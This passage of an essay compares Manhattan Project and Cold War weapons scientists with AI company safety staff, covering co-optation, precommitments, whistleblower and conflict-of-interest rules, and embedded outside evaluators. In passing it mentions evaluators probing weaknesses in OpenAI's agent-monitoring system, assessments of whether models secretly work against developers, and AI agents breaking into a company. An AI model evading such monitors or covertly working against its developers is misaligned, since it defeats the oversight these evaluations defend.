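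Richard Feynman, another physicist at Los Alamos, said ruefully that in the race against the clock he forgot to think about why he had joined, according to Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*. He hadn't asked himself whether the bomb was justified without a German rival. His case differs from conversion, because he hadn't come to believe that it was, and from constraint, because nobody was stopping him from saying that it wasn't.

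The scientists also misunderstood what the project was for. IEER's *Always the Target* reports that several of them told a researcher they had expected Germany to be the target until it surrendered. But in May 1943, two years before the surrender, a committee of senior officials had already discussed dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet.

### Chicago's report, petition and poll

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, a group of officials advising on atomic weapons, recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, which had achieved the first controlled chain reaction in 1942, objected. Ten days after the recommendation, seven of them, led by James Franck, sent the government a report that argued for demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. They thought a surprise attack would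 lose America the world's support, start an arms race and make international control of nuclear weapons harder.

Leo Szilard, one of the seven, had helped start the project in 1939 by drafting Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about a possible German bomb. He now organized a petition against using the American bomb. The first version, which 59 people signed, asked the president to rule out atomic attacks in the current phase of the war. Szilard softened it to win more support, and the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), accepted that America might use the bomb if it published its peace terms in detail and Japan still refused to surrender. Seventy people signed it, including two soldiers assigned to the laboratory.

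The laboratory's director, Farrington Daniels, polled a larger group that July. About two-thirds of the academic staff he asked took part, casting 150 votes (Daniels, 1945, *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*).

| Preferred use of the bomb | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| A military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender | 69 | 46% |
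| A demonstration in America with Japanese observers, then a new chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
| A public demonstration, but no military use | 16 | 11% |
| No use in this war, and as much secrecy as possible | 3 | 2% |

Only 15% supported unrestricted military use. But the most popular choice, a "military demonstration in Japan", is ambiguous because it could mean an explosion over an empty bay or an attack on a naval base. If the 69 people who chose it meant an attack, 61% of respondents accepted some military use from the start. None of the options was to stop building the bomb. Like their colleagues at Los Alamos, most of the Chicago scientists stayed in their jobs, though they argued more.

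### Why Los Alamos argued less

Workload is an obvious explanation. Los Alamos was racing to assemble the bombs, while Chicago had largely solved its main problems, so its scientists had time to discuss the postwar world. They were also further from the weapon. Someone who has spent two years on a bomb that is almost ready to test has more reason to want to see it work, and escalation of commitment may strengthen that desire.

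Los Alamos produced less political dissent than Chicago, even though its scientists could discuss technical work more freely. Byers found that the Army ordered the Chicago scientists to meet only in twos and threes, but the younger ones organized seminars anyway. Los Alamos held regular meetings where scientists with the right badge could discuss work from the whole laboratory. Isolation probably mattered more than secrecy, because people at Los Alamos could seldom leave, even for a day in Santa Fe, and mostly heard the opinions of others who were building the bomb.

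Leadership probably mattered as well. Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born physicist at Los Alamos, received Szilard's petition and considered circulating it, but Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists had no business applying such political pressure. Teller later said he was ashamed of giving in, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). He gave Szilard a different account at the time, writing in *Edward Teller’s Reply to Szilard’s Request* (1945) that he had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him, and that using it in combat might be the best way to convince people that another war would be fatal. He also thought that having built the bomb by accident of history didn't entitle scientists to a say in its use. He didn't mention Oppenheimer's advice in the letter, though he told Oppenheimer he believed the letter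 agreed with Oppenheimer's views.

The dissenters at Chicago had senior allies. Franck was a Nobel laureate who had helped introduce chlorine gas as a German officer in the First World War and deeply regretted it. He had reportedly joined the project on condition that he could tell top officials what he thought about using the bomb. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago work, favoured military use, but he forwarded the Franck Report and asked for the poll.

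These differences would all have influenced dissent in the same direction, so comparing two laboratories can't show which ones mattered. Oak Ridge, the site in Tennessee, offers a little more evidence. The petition spread quickly among its scientists until the military stopped it. Oak Ridge was isolated and secretive too, so those conditions alone didn't prevent dissent, although its research laboratory had also finished much of its wartime work. Nobody circulated the petition at Los Alamos, so the lack of signatures doesn't show that the scientists there would have refused to sign.

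### How the objections failed

The government asked four leading scientists, Oppenheimer, Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, to comment on the bomb's first use. In the *Science Panel’s Report to the Interim Committee* (16 June 1945), they wrote that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also disclaimed any special competence in political, social or military problems. Oppenheimer had thus advised on the same kind of question that he told Teller to leave alone.

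The panel's role resembles formal co-optation. The Interim Committee had recommended using the bomb two weeks before the four scientists reported, and on 21 June it merely confirmed that decision. The panel also suggested telling Russia, France and China about the weapon in advance and inviting their cooperation, but the committee thought President Truman should only mention to the Soviets that America was preparing to use a new kind of weapon. The panel may not have been unanimous. Lawrence reportedly told a friend after Hiroshima that he had favoured a demonstration and that the four had argued about it for an hour, but he later said the discussion had lasted about ten minutes.

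Groves made sure that Szilard's petition went through official channels, and kept it until August. An assistant to the secretary of war then filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it. Szilard had told colleagues at the other sites that they, unlike Germans under the Nazis, could protest without risking their lives or liberty. This was true, but they did risk their careers. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History found that few signers kept working in the weapons industry after the war. Many couldn't get security clearance, though others no longer wanted such jobs. Officials also drew up lists that marked each signer as "Important" or "Not Important" and often recorded when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition, infers that the lists were meant for retaliation.

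Groves had been looking for something to use against Szilard even before the final petition. In a letter published as *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945*, he asked Winston Churchill's scientific adviser about a conversation with Szilard two years earlier. He found nothing he could use.

### Oppenheimer and Bethe on the hydrogen bomb

After the war, Oppenheimer chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the government asked the committee about building a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote in the *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* (1949) that the weapon's "extreme dangers to mankind" wholly outweighed any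 military advantage. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, went further and called the weapon evil in any light.

Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950. According to the essay *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer offered to resign as chairman, but the head of the commission refused. Oppenheimer went on advising a programme he had opposed. Early in 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design. Oppenheimer later testified that the new programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that", as quoted in Polenberg (2002), *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*.

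Oppenheimer changed his mind partly because he learned something new. In 1949 he had doubted that the hydrogen bomb would work, and the new design largely resolved those doubts. But it did not resolve the objection that the bomb endangered mankind, which is, if anything, stronger for a bomb that works. He could still have argued that the Soviets would find the same design, which is a reason to build it whether or not it is "technically sweet". He testified that at Los Alamos he "would have done anything that I was asked to do", which sounds more like obedience than a change in his values.

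In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance, even though he had accepted President Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb and stayed on to help. The revocation followed a hearing about his past links with communists and his earlier opposition to the bomb. The commissioners said they based their decision on his character and associations, but many scientists thought he was being punished for unwelcome advice. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the council of the American Physical Society warned that an adviser who feared such treatment might give advice that was "politically safe rather than technically valid".

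Many scientists threatened to respond, but Wilson remembered that very little happened. They could have resigned as government advisers, but instead others almost immediately filled the gap Oppenheimer had left. Wilson had fallen out with Oppenheimer over the years because he thought Oppenheimer had adopted a militaristic answer to the Soviet threat. After the hearing the two became friends again, and Wilson found him more like the man he had admired at Los Alamos. Wilson thought this was because Oppenheimer no longer had official responsibilities. If he was right, the job had affected what Oppenheimer said, and perhaps what he thought, without changing him permanently. But the government had also just humiliated Oppenheimer, which could have changed his views by itself.

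Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, testified at the same hearing that he and his colleagues started thinking about the moral implications only when the bomb fell on Japan. In 1949 he refused to work on the hydrogen bomb and argued against it in public. He changed his mind after the Korean War began and Teller and Ulam found a workable design, and he spent several months of 1952 at Los Alamos helping to build the weapon. He later said that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't, and that he had hoped to be a force for disarmament from the inside. He also said he sometimes wished he were a more consistent idealist.

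Unlike many people who make this argument, Bethe could later point to results. He advised President Eisenhower on detecting secret nuclear tests, work that contributed to the 1963 treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Officials might have listened to him less if he had stayed away from weapons work. But he was already one of the world's leading physicists, and Rotblat, who had left, also influenced arms control through the Pugwash conferences of scientists from both sides of the Cold War.

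### How recruits at Livermore came to accept weapons work

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied a later generation of weapons scientists in the 1980s. He had campaigned against nuclear weapons, and he moved near the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California to find out why its staff saw them so differently. He couldn't watch their classified work, so he relied on interviews and taking part in town life. In *Nuclear Rites* (1996), he described a workforce that included liberals, churchgoers and people who had opposed the Vietnam War.

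Many weapons designers had come for the interesting physics and the equipment, and to escape the competition for university jobs. Few seem to have arrived with a settled view of why the work was right. At the laboratory they learned the justification that nuclear weapons exist to prevent war, so designers make things that nobody will ever use. Some said they would be less comfortable designing conventional weapons, because armies use those.

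Gusterson thought that everyday routines strengthened this belief. Investigators looked into a recruit's private life before granting clearance, and from then on he couldn't discuss his work with his family. Taking part in nuclear tests gradually turned him from a novice into a trusted expert, and each success made the weapons seem more controllable. In Gusterson's account, scientists thought about ethics but mostly treated it as a private matter. A laboratory can apparently lead its staff to accept its purpose without forbidding them to question it.

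He met these people after they had joined, so he had to rely on their memories of what they had believed before. People who thought nuclear weapons were plainly wrong seldom applied, so selection explains some of the agreement he found. The theory of deterrence may also be correct, but the laboratory taught it to people who had already taken the job and therefore had good reason to hope it was.

Open dissent could still put an insider's job at risk long after the Cold War. James Doyle, a political scientist who had worked at Los Alamos for 17 years, reportedly lost his job in 2014 after publishing an article that questioned the value of nuclear weapons. He had written it in his own time and obtained the laboratory's clearance before publication, according to a letter of protest from the Committee of Concerned Scientists (2014).

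### How far the comparison with AI companies holds

Many people joined Los Alamos because they feared that Nazi Germany would build the bomb first, and fear of a worse rival now brings people to AI companies too. Nearly all the physicists kept working after Germany was out of the race. AI staff haven't faced this test because their competitors are still racing, but the precedent should worry anyone who says she is racing only because others are. The physicists also had no equity. If curiosity, loyalty and momentum were enough to keep them at work, paying AI safety staff in cash instead of equity would still leave much of the pressure to keep going.

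The war makes the physicists' choice easier to defend than it would have been in peacetime. Soldiers were dying every day, and a scientist could reasonably believe that finishing the bomb a month sooner would save thousands of lives. AI could also save lives, for example by speeding up medical research, but the harm from a month's delay is much less clear and immediate.

Los Alamos staff were also far less free to leave than AI researchers are. Some were soldiers, a young civilian who resigned might be drafted, and Rotblat's case shows what the authorities could do even to someone who had permission to leave. An AI researcher can resign tomorrow, explain why in public and probably find another good job within weeks. Her decision to stay is therefore better evidence of what she believes than a physicist's was in 1945, although, unlike him, she may lose unvested shares by leaving.

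The state controlled the bomb, while private companies control most advanced AI. In The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*, the political scientist John Mark Hansen argues that the Chicago scientists wanted civilians to decide about new technology through an open democratic process, and that executives now make many such decisions out of public view. Teller declined to protest partly because he thought the responsibility belonged to the people as a whole. That was a weak excuse in 1945, when the public didn't know the bomb existed. It is no stronger at an AI company, where a researcher who leaves the decision to others mostly leaves it to her managers.

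## Precautions an individual can take

Feynman forgot to think about why he had joined the Manhattan Project, and an AI insider could do the same. She can't remove every pressure on her judgement, but she can take precautions that help her remember her reasons for joining and act when they no longer apply.

A safety-minded researcher could also decline to join. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that one more researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much, even if she resists the incentives, and that a contract may forbid her to take an important safety discovery outside the company. Independent judgement would not free her from such a contract.

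80,000 Hours is more open to these jobs. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in August 2024) favours some roles aimed at reducing catastrophic risks, but only for people who are willing to leave. The charity thinks the best candidates are less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure, though Babcock and Loewenstein's experiments suggest that this is hard to judge in oneself. The charity also discloses that it may be biased, because Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president.

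### Joe Carlsmith's terms for joining Anthropic

Carlsmith's announcement of November 2025 describes in unusual detail how he tried to protect himself from co-optation. He put his views on record before he started at Anthropic. He thought that companies like Anthropic were building technology with a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that nobody had an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe. He also considered himself substantially more worried about AI turning against people than the typical Anthropic employee.

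A record like this guards against conversion, which people can easily miss if they forget what they used to think. If Carlsmith puts the danger at 2% in 2028, he and his readers will know how much his estimate has changed. But the record is less useful for detecting a change in the risks he is willing to accept. He already held these alarming views when he took the job, so he could keep them and still go along with steadily more dangerous decisions.

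To limit constraints on his writing, he agreed with Anthropic in advance on what he could publish. He needs approval only to write about his own work there, such as his work on the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He can write freely about anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he is speaking for himself, though he planned to keep the communications staff informally updated. The agreement leaves him freer to share opinions than facts, because he still can't reveal confidential information. He also expected informal pressure, closer public scrutiny of his writing, and being busy, any of which can lead an employee to write less without either side breaking an agreement.

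Carlsmith's plan to stay financially able to leave depends on his spending as much as on his shares. For example, a hypothetical researcher with $360,000 in savings unconnected with AI could live on them for three years after resigning if she spends $120,000 a year, but for only about 14 months if she moves to a bigger house and spends $300,000. 80,000 Hours advises people to keep asking whether a recent decision has made it harder to leave. However, savings don't make it easier to disappoint colleagues.

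Contact with outsiders is meant to counter the influence of those colleagues. Carlsmith promised to make a conscious effort to keep talking to people with varied views on AI. 80,000 Hours warns against talking only to people whose income depends on the company's success, and suggests that researchers spend some of their working time with an outside safety group. In an online debate about these jobs, someone proposed asking friends to watch for signs of capture and to hold an intervention if they saw any. A sceptic replied that people have no idea how hard such drift is to resist, and guessed, without data, that at most one safety-minded recruit in ten would remain useful to the cause. Friends may also miss the signs, because they see little of the insider's work and she may not be allowed to tell them about the decision that ought to worry them.

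Carlsmith also said that he would see it as a strong reason to leave if he couldn't do roughly the amount and type of public writing he wanted, given his other priorities. This condition leaves much open to interpretation. Working at Anthropic could change how much he wants to write or give him new priorities that leave less time for it, and he could still have stronger reasons to stay. He thought it possible that Anthropic should one day drop out of the race unilaterally, but he didn't say under what conditions, and a reader asked him to specify them.

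He wrote that if he came to see the job as a mistake, he hoped to admit it and leave. But that plan relies on his own judgement, and even a sincere person whose judgement has shifted may never conclude that the job was a mistake.

### Conditions that another person can check

A precommitment is more usable if it has an observable trigger, a date, an action and an outside person who checks. Here are two versions of a precommitment for a hypothetical safety researcher.

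| | Vague | Precise |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The company stops taking safety seriously | The company releases its most capable model yet and publishes no outside test results within 30 days |
| Date | None | Checks on 1 March and 1 September each year |
| Action | Think hard about leaving | Ask to stop work on the next model, and resign if managers refuse or don't answer within 60 days |
| Outside check | None | A friend with no money in AI keeps a signed copy and phones on both dates |

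The vague version would hardly ever force her to act, because a company with a safety team and a published policy can always claim to take safety seriously. The precise trigger is public, so the friend can check it without relying on her account or needing her to reveal secrets. Fixed dates matter because a company that changes gradually may never give her an obvious moment to stop and think. They would also help the official in Thomson's effectiveness trap, who could promise to object by a certain day, with or without a promotion.

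Because her rule is precise, a company could technically satisfy it by publishing a thin set of outside tests. The rule would also miss dangers she hadn't thought of, and few people in 2023 would have written one about a swarm of AI agents breaking into another company. The most worrying decisions may never become public. For those, she could prepare an internal action, such as a written objection, and ask a colleague to check that she sends it, but the colleague works under the same pressures.

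80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging people who applied for risk-reducing roles to try out for other roles instead. A researcher could also write one sentence on her first day about how her work is supposed to reduce risk, and twice a year ask the friend whether her current work still fits it. This is meant to catch the small steps that Staw and Moore's group described, none of which seems large enough to resign over.

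Even modest intentions need dates, as an exchange under Carlsmith's announcement shows. A reader asked why he hadn't signed the public call for a prohibition on superintelligence, which would last until there was strong public support and a scientific consensus that it was safe. He replied that he wanted to work out, and ideally write up, what kind of public support such a rule should require. He said he hadn't yet had a chance to do so and might still sign. His reason is respectable, but an intention with no date can stay open for years without anyone deciding to drop it. He could have promised to sign or publish his objection by the end of January.

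Hardly any AI insiders appear to have published conditions with all four parts, so nobody can work out how often they keep them.

### Room to learn

Carlsmith deliberately made no promise to avoid learning things that would bring his views closer to those of his new colleagues, because he saw no strong enough reason to mistrust his future conclusions. A rule strict enough that a person couldn't reason her way out of it would also block that kind of learning.

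In an invented example, 100 insiders each promise to resign if their company trains a model above a certain size. When it does so two years later, 50 still think they should leave, 30 have learned something that makes the model less worrying, and 20 have changed their minds because of money and their colleagues' influence. If the promise is binding, all 100 resign, 30 of them by mistake. If they can reconsider, 50 stay, 20 of them by mistake. The binding promise is better only if a mistaken decision to stay does more than one and a half times as much harm as a mistaken resignation. If only 10 had learned something and 40 had been swayed, the threshold would fall to a quarter as much harm. Nobody knows the real proportions, and most of those swayed would sincerely believe they had learned something that justified staying.

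An insider can soften the dilemma by committing to actions in advance while staying free to change her beliefs. She could let herself change the rule only on one of the fixed dates, after her friend has read her written reasons, and with a six-month delay before the change takes effect. If the trigger comes before then, the old rule applies. The delay removes much of the temptation to rewrite a promise just as it starts to bind, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. But she might occasionally have to resign over something that no longer worries her. A gentler rule would require her to spend a month away from work and talk to three informed critics before deciding whether to resign. A false alarm would then do her much less harm, but the final decision would again depend on the judgement she was trying to guard against.

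### Experiments on self-binding

For two decades, the best-known evidence that people can usefully bind themselves was a study of deadlines whose results can no longer be relied on. *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002) reported that students and professionals chose to set themselves deadlines with penalties, and that these improved their work, though less than evenly spaced deadlines set by someone else. The journal retracted the paper on 2 September 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026).

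In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2026) examined the data from the proofreading experiment in Ariely and Wertenbroch's paper. In one group, 18 of the 20 participants had a "twin" who had made exactly the same number of corrections on each of three texts. Simonsohn and his colleagues concluded that someone had tampered with the data or made them up. Ariely said that the data couldn't be trusted and that he wasn't sure how this had happened. Wertenbroch, who had never had access to the data, asked for the retraction.

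Hyndman and Bisin had already repeated the proofreading experiment with 124 people in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* (2025). Participants had three weeks to correct three tedious texts, earned 20 cents for each error they found and lost $2 for each day they were late. Some got weekly deadlines, some could set their own, and the rest had only the final date. About nine in ten of those who could set binding deadlines did so, but this made no measurable difference to how many errors they found, how late they were or how much they earned. Fewer than half of all the participants handed in all three texts.

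Wertenbroch pointed out that whether people want to bind themselves is a separate question from whether they benefit from it. Other research, such as studies of saving and smoking, suggests the wish is fairly common. An insider who writes a list of conditions may therefore feel safer without being safer.

Binding rules may do harm. Burger, Charness and Lynham (2010) found that regular deadlines neither reduced procrastination nor helped people finish a long task. In the version that Hyndman and Bisin describe, participants could earn $95 by studying for 75 hours over five weeks. More than 60% of those who could spread the hours as they liked succeeded, compared with about 40% of those who had to meet weekly targets. Some of them may have given up after one bad week. An insider whose only rule is to resign after a breach could have a similar problem, because once she has failed to resign,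 she has no rule left. A second rule that requires a smaller step would help, such as telling her friend in writing why she stayed.

The evidence is better for if-then plans, which psychologists call implementation intentions. For example, a person who wants to exercise more might decide that if it is Tuesday at six, she will go to the pool. *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, a review of 94 tests, found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan did better than about 74% of people without one. A later review of 642 tests found effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. Plans worked better when they had an explicit if-then form, when people rehearsed them and when people were highly motivated to reach the goal.

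That last finding limits how far the results apply to leaving a well-paid job. If-then plans help people who still want something but forget, get distracted or put it off. An insider who has been converted no longer wants what she wanted when she wrote the plan. The stakes are also higher, because someone who skips the pool loses very little and can go next Tuesday, whereas resigning may cost millions of dollars in unvested shares and is hard to undo. The cue is also less clear than a time of day, since colleagues may argue for weeks about whether a test result is alarming.

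If-then plans are more promising for small acts an insider still wants to do but may find awkward. For example, she could decide that if a manager asks her to soften a finding, she will keep the original wording and reply in writing the same day. Resigning is harder to practise, but she could keep a resignation letter drafted and go to one interview a year outside the AI companies. She would also learn from the interviews what she would give up by leaving, which may be less than she fears.

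## Legal and organizational safeguards

An insider's private precautions can fail if she stops wanting to use them. Laws, employment rules and outside inspectors depend less on her resolve, but each addresses only some of the pressures on her.

| Safeguard | Pressure it targets | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower laws | Fear of dismissal, secrecy contracts | Courts and public agencies |
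| Divestment, recusal, cash pay | Personal gain from the company's shares | Ethics officials in government, managers in a company |
| Waiting periods | Hope of a job at a company she tests | Government, or the employer through a contract |
| Outside evaluators | An outlook that everyone inside shares | The company, which grants the access |
| Joint statements | Fear of speaking alone | Nobody |

### Whistleblower laws

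California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most capable models from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Employees don't have to show that the danger is illegal, so SB 53 partly closes the gap that the Right to Warn signers complained about. Employees can sue if their employer retaliates.

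The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer in a pretraining job like Jacob Coxon's probably wouldn't qualify. Covered employees must take their concern to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate. A general fear that nobody knows how to control superintelligence may not count as a specific danger.

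Outside evaluators aren't on the list of protected recipients. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

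The European Union's whistleblower directive protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as current employees. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. A worker can report to her company or to a public authority, and can go public if neither acts in time or if the danger to the public is imminent. The report has to concern a breach, but ignoring a danger may itself be one, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Courts and authorities in EU member states enforce the protection, so it may be of little use to a researcher employed in San Francisco.

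U.S. Senator Charles Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would cover employees and contractors nationwide and let them report a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, even if no other law forbids that failure. They could complain to the Department of Labor and then go to court. Congress doesn't appear to have passed the bill by early December 2026.

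SB 53 also requires the largest developers to give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and brief directors every quarter. OpenAI already had its hotline, and since 2024 Anthropic's scaling policy has let staff anonymously report breaches of the policy. These channels could resolve a misunderstanding quickly, but they are less useful to someone whose concern leaders have already heard and rejected.

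No study has tested these protections in AI. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 large American fraud cases. Of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them out or substantially changed their duties. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government often gives whistleblowers a share of the money it recovers, but only 14% elsewhere. That suggests rewards encourage whistleblowing more than promises of protection do. But these rewards require an illegal act and money to recover, and a dangerous training run may involve neither.

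### Conflict-of-interest rules

American federal officials commit a crime if they take a substantial part in a decision that affects their own financial interests. They usually have to sell the asset or stay out of the decision. A tester at the government's AI centre who owns Anthropic shares would therefore usually have to sell them before evaluating Claude. The rule doesn't cover Anthropic's own testers, who can hold millions of dollars of the company's shares.

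Anthropic sets a stricter standard for outsiders than for its own staff. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. The same reasoning applies to the employees who write Anthropic's risk reports. Recusal wouldn't work for them, because nearly all their colleagues hold shares too and almost nobody would be left to decide. Having the team sell their shares, or paying them in cash, would be more practical. No company has published a trial of either, and the experiments with auditors suggest that some bias would remain.

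Waiting periods are meant to stop officials from doing favours for a future employer. Senior American bank examiners, for example, can't work for a bank they supervised for a year after leaving their agency. The economists Marc Law and Cheryl Long compared state utility commissioners and found that those in states with revolving-door laws were less likely to take private-sector jobs afterwards. They also had less expertise and served shorter terms, which fits critics' prediction that such rules deter recruits, though the states may have differed in other ways.

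The cost could be especially high in AI. Suppose a government tester earns $150,000 and could earn $600,000 at an AI company. If a one-year ban forces her to take a $200,000 job elsewhere first, she loses $400,000. Over a two-year appointment, that is $200,000 a year, more than her government salary. A ban that covered only the companies whose models she had tested would be cheaper, but there are so few leading companies that it might still exclude most of her possible employers. It would also weaken the incentive to do accurate work, since Kempf's credit analysts became more accurate when their chances of a bank job improved.

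Recruits give up almost nothing by disclosing a conflict of interest, but disclosure can backfire. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked students to estimate the value of jars of coins that they saw only briefly from a distance. Other students, who could examine the jars closely, advised them. When advisers earned more for an accurate estimate, they suggested $16.48 on average. When they earned more if the estimator guessed high, and the estimator didn't know this, they suggested $20.16 on average. When the experimenters disclosed this conflict to the estimator, the average suggestion was $24.16.

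The students who received the advice discounted it by about $6 when they knew about the conflict, instead of $3, but that didn't make up for the extra $4 of exaggeration. Advisers may have felt that a warning gave them permission to exaggerate, or expected the discount and tried to offset it. An insider who mentions her shares before defending her company could do either without meaning to.

The experiment used strangers who would never deal with each other again and couldn't avoid the conflict of interest. In later research by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict were more likely to refuse it if they had to disclose it. Disclosure may therefore work best when an employee can still turn down the shares.

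### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei and Altman both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Under Amodei's commitment, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the evaluators would check the company's safety practices, report incidents and assess the training process as well as finished models. An evaluator who doesn't depend on the company for shares, promotion or friends could notice something that everyone inside has learned to accept.

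The companies then negotiated separately with each group. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that both companies had first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared trade secrets would leak. The main terms of the agreements differ a good deal.

| Evaluator | Company | Task | What it may publish |
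|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Broad risk assessments, with six staff inside | Its findings, after narrowly defined redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological part of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, with six staff for four months | Two reports, after redactions of confidential information |
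| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, for six weeks | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of models' inner workings during training | Lessons from the work, which mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

METR also plans to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and the systems that watch for misbehaviour. OpenAI acknowledged that the first of these assessments would be narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright.

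Funding for embedded evaluators also varies. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, does the work. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Transluce, a non-profit, said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it would take no payment, though OpenAI provides the computing power and workspace. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which should help it withstand losing a company's goodwill.

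OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce said its access wasn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. When Apollo's staff are contacted by someone OpenAI hasn't approved, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

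That rule makes Apollo much less useful to a worried insider, who might otherwise have confided in an informed evaluator on site. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners and deserved some credit for acting voluntarily.

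### What the evaluators had reported by December

METR has published the most. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and in October METR reported several new weaknesses. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that same month, under older terms that let Anthropic veto their review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

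The first large test of the new arrangement came in November. METR's staff had spent 11 weeks going through Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Their best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI for research caused about 80% of the speed-up.

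Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the risks from automated R&D, which 80,000 Hours describes as AI speeding up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August, the company said its models hadn't reached it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. METR would have been unlikely to publish that disagreement if it had adopted Anthropic's outlook.

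METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The report described what kinds of evidence were missing, but readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic's concern is serious, since publishing methods for faster AI research could speed up the race. Still, the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, which makes METR's independence more important.

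The report also couldn't make Anthropic act. Days later the company released Mythos 5.2 and again decided that the model didn't cross the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz argued that nobody could say this with confidence after METR's estimate. He acknowledged that the estimate was for a different internal model, though he considered the two reasonably close in capabilities.

OpenAI's embedded assessors have reported less because they have just started. Transluce's six-week assessment begins in early December, and Apollo's four-month assessment runs into 2027.

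### Whether evaluators could be co-opted

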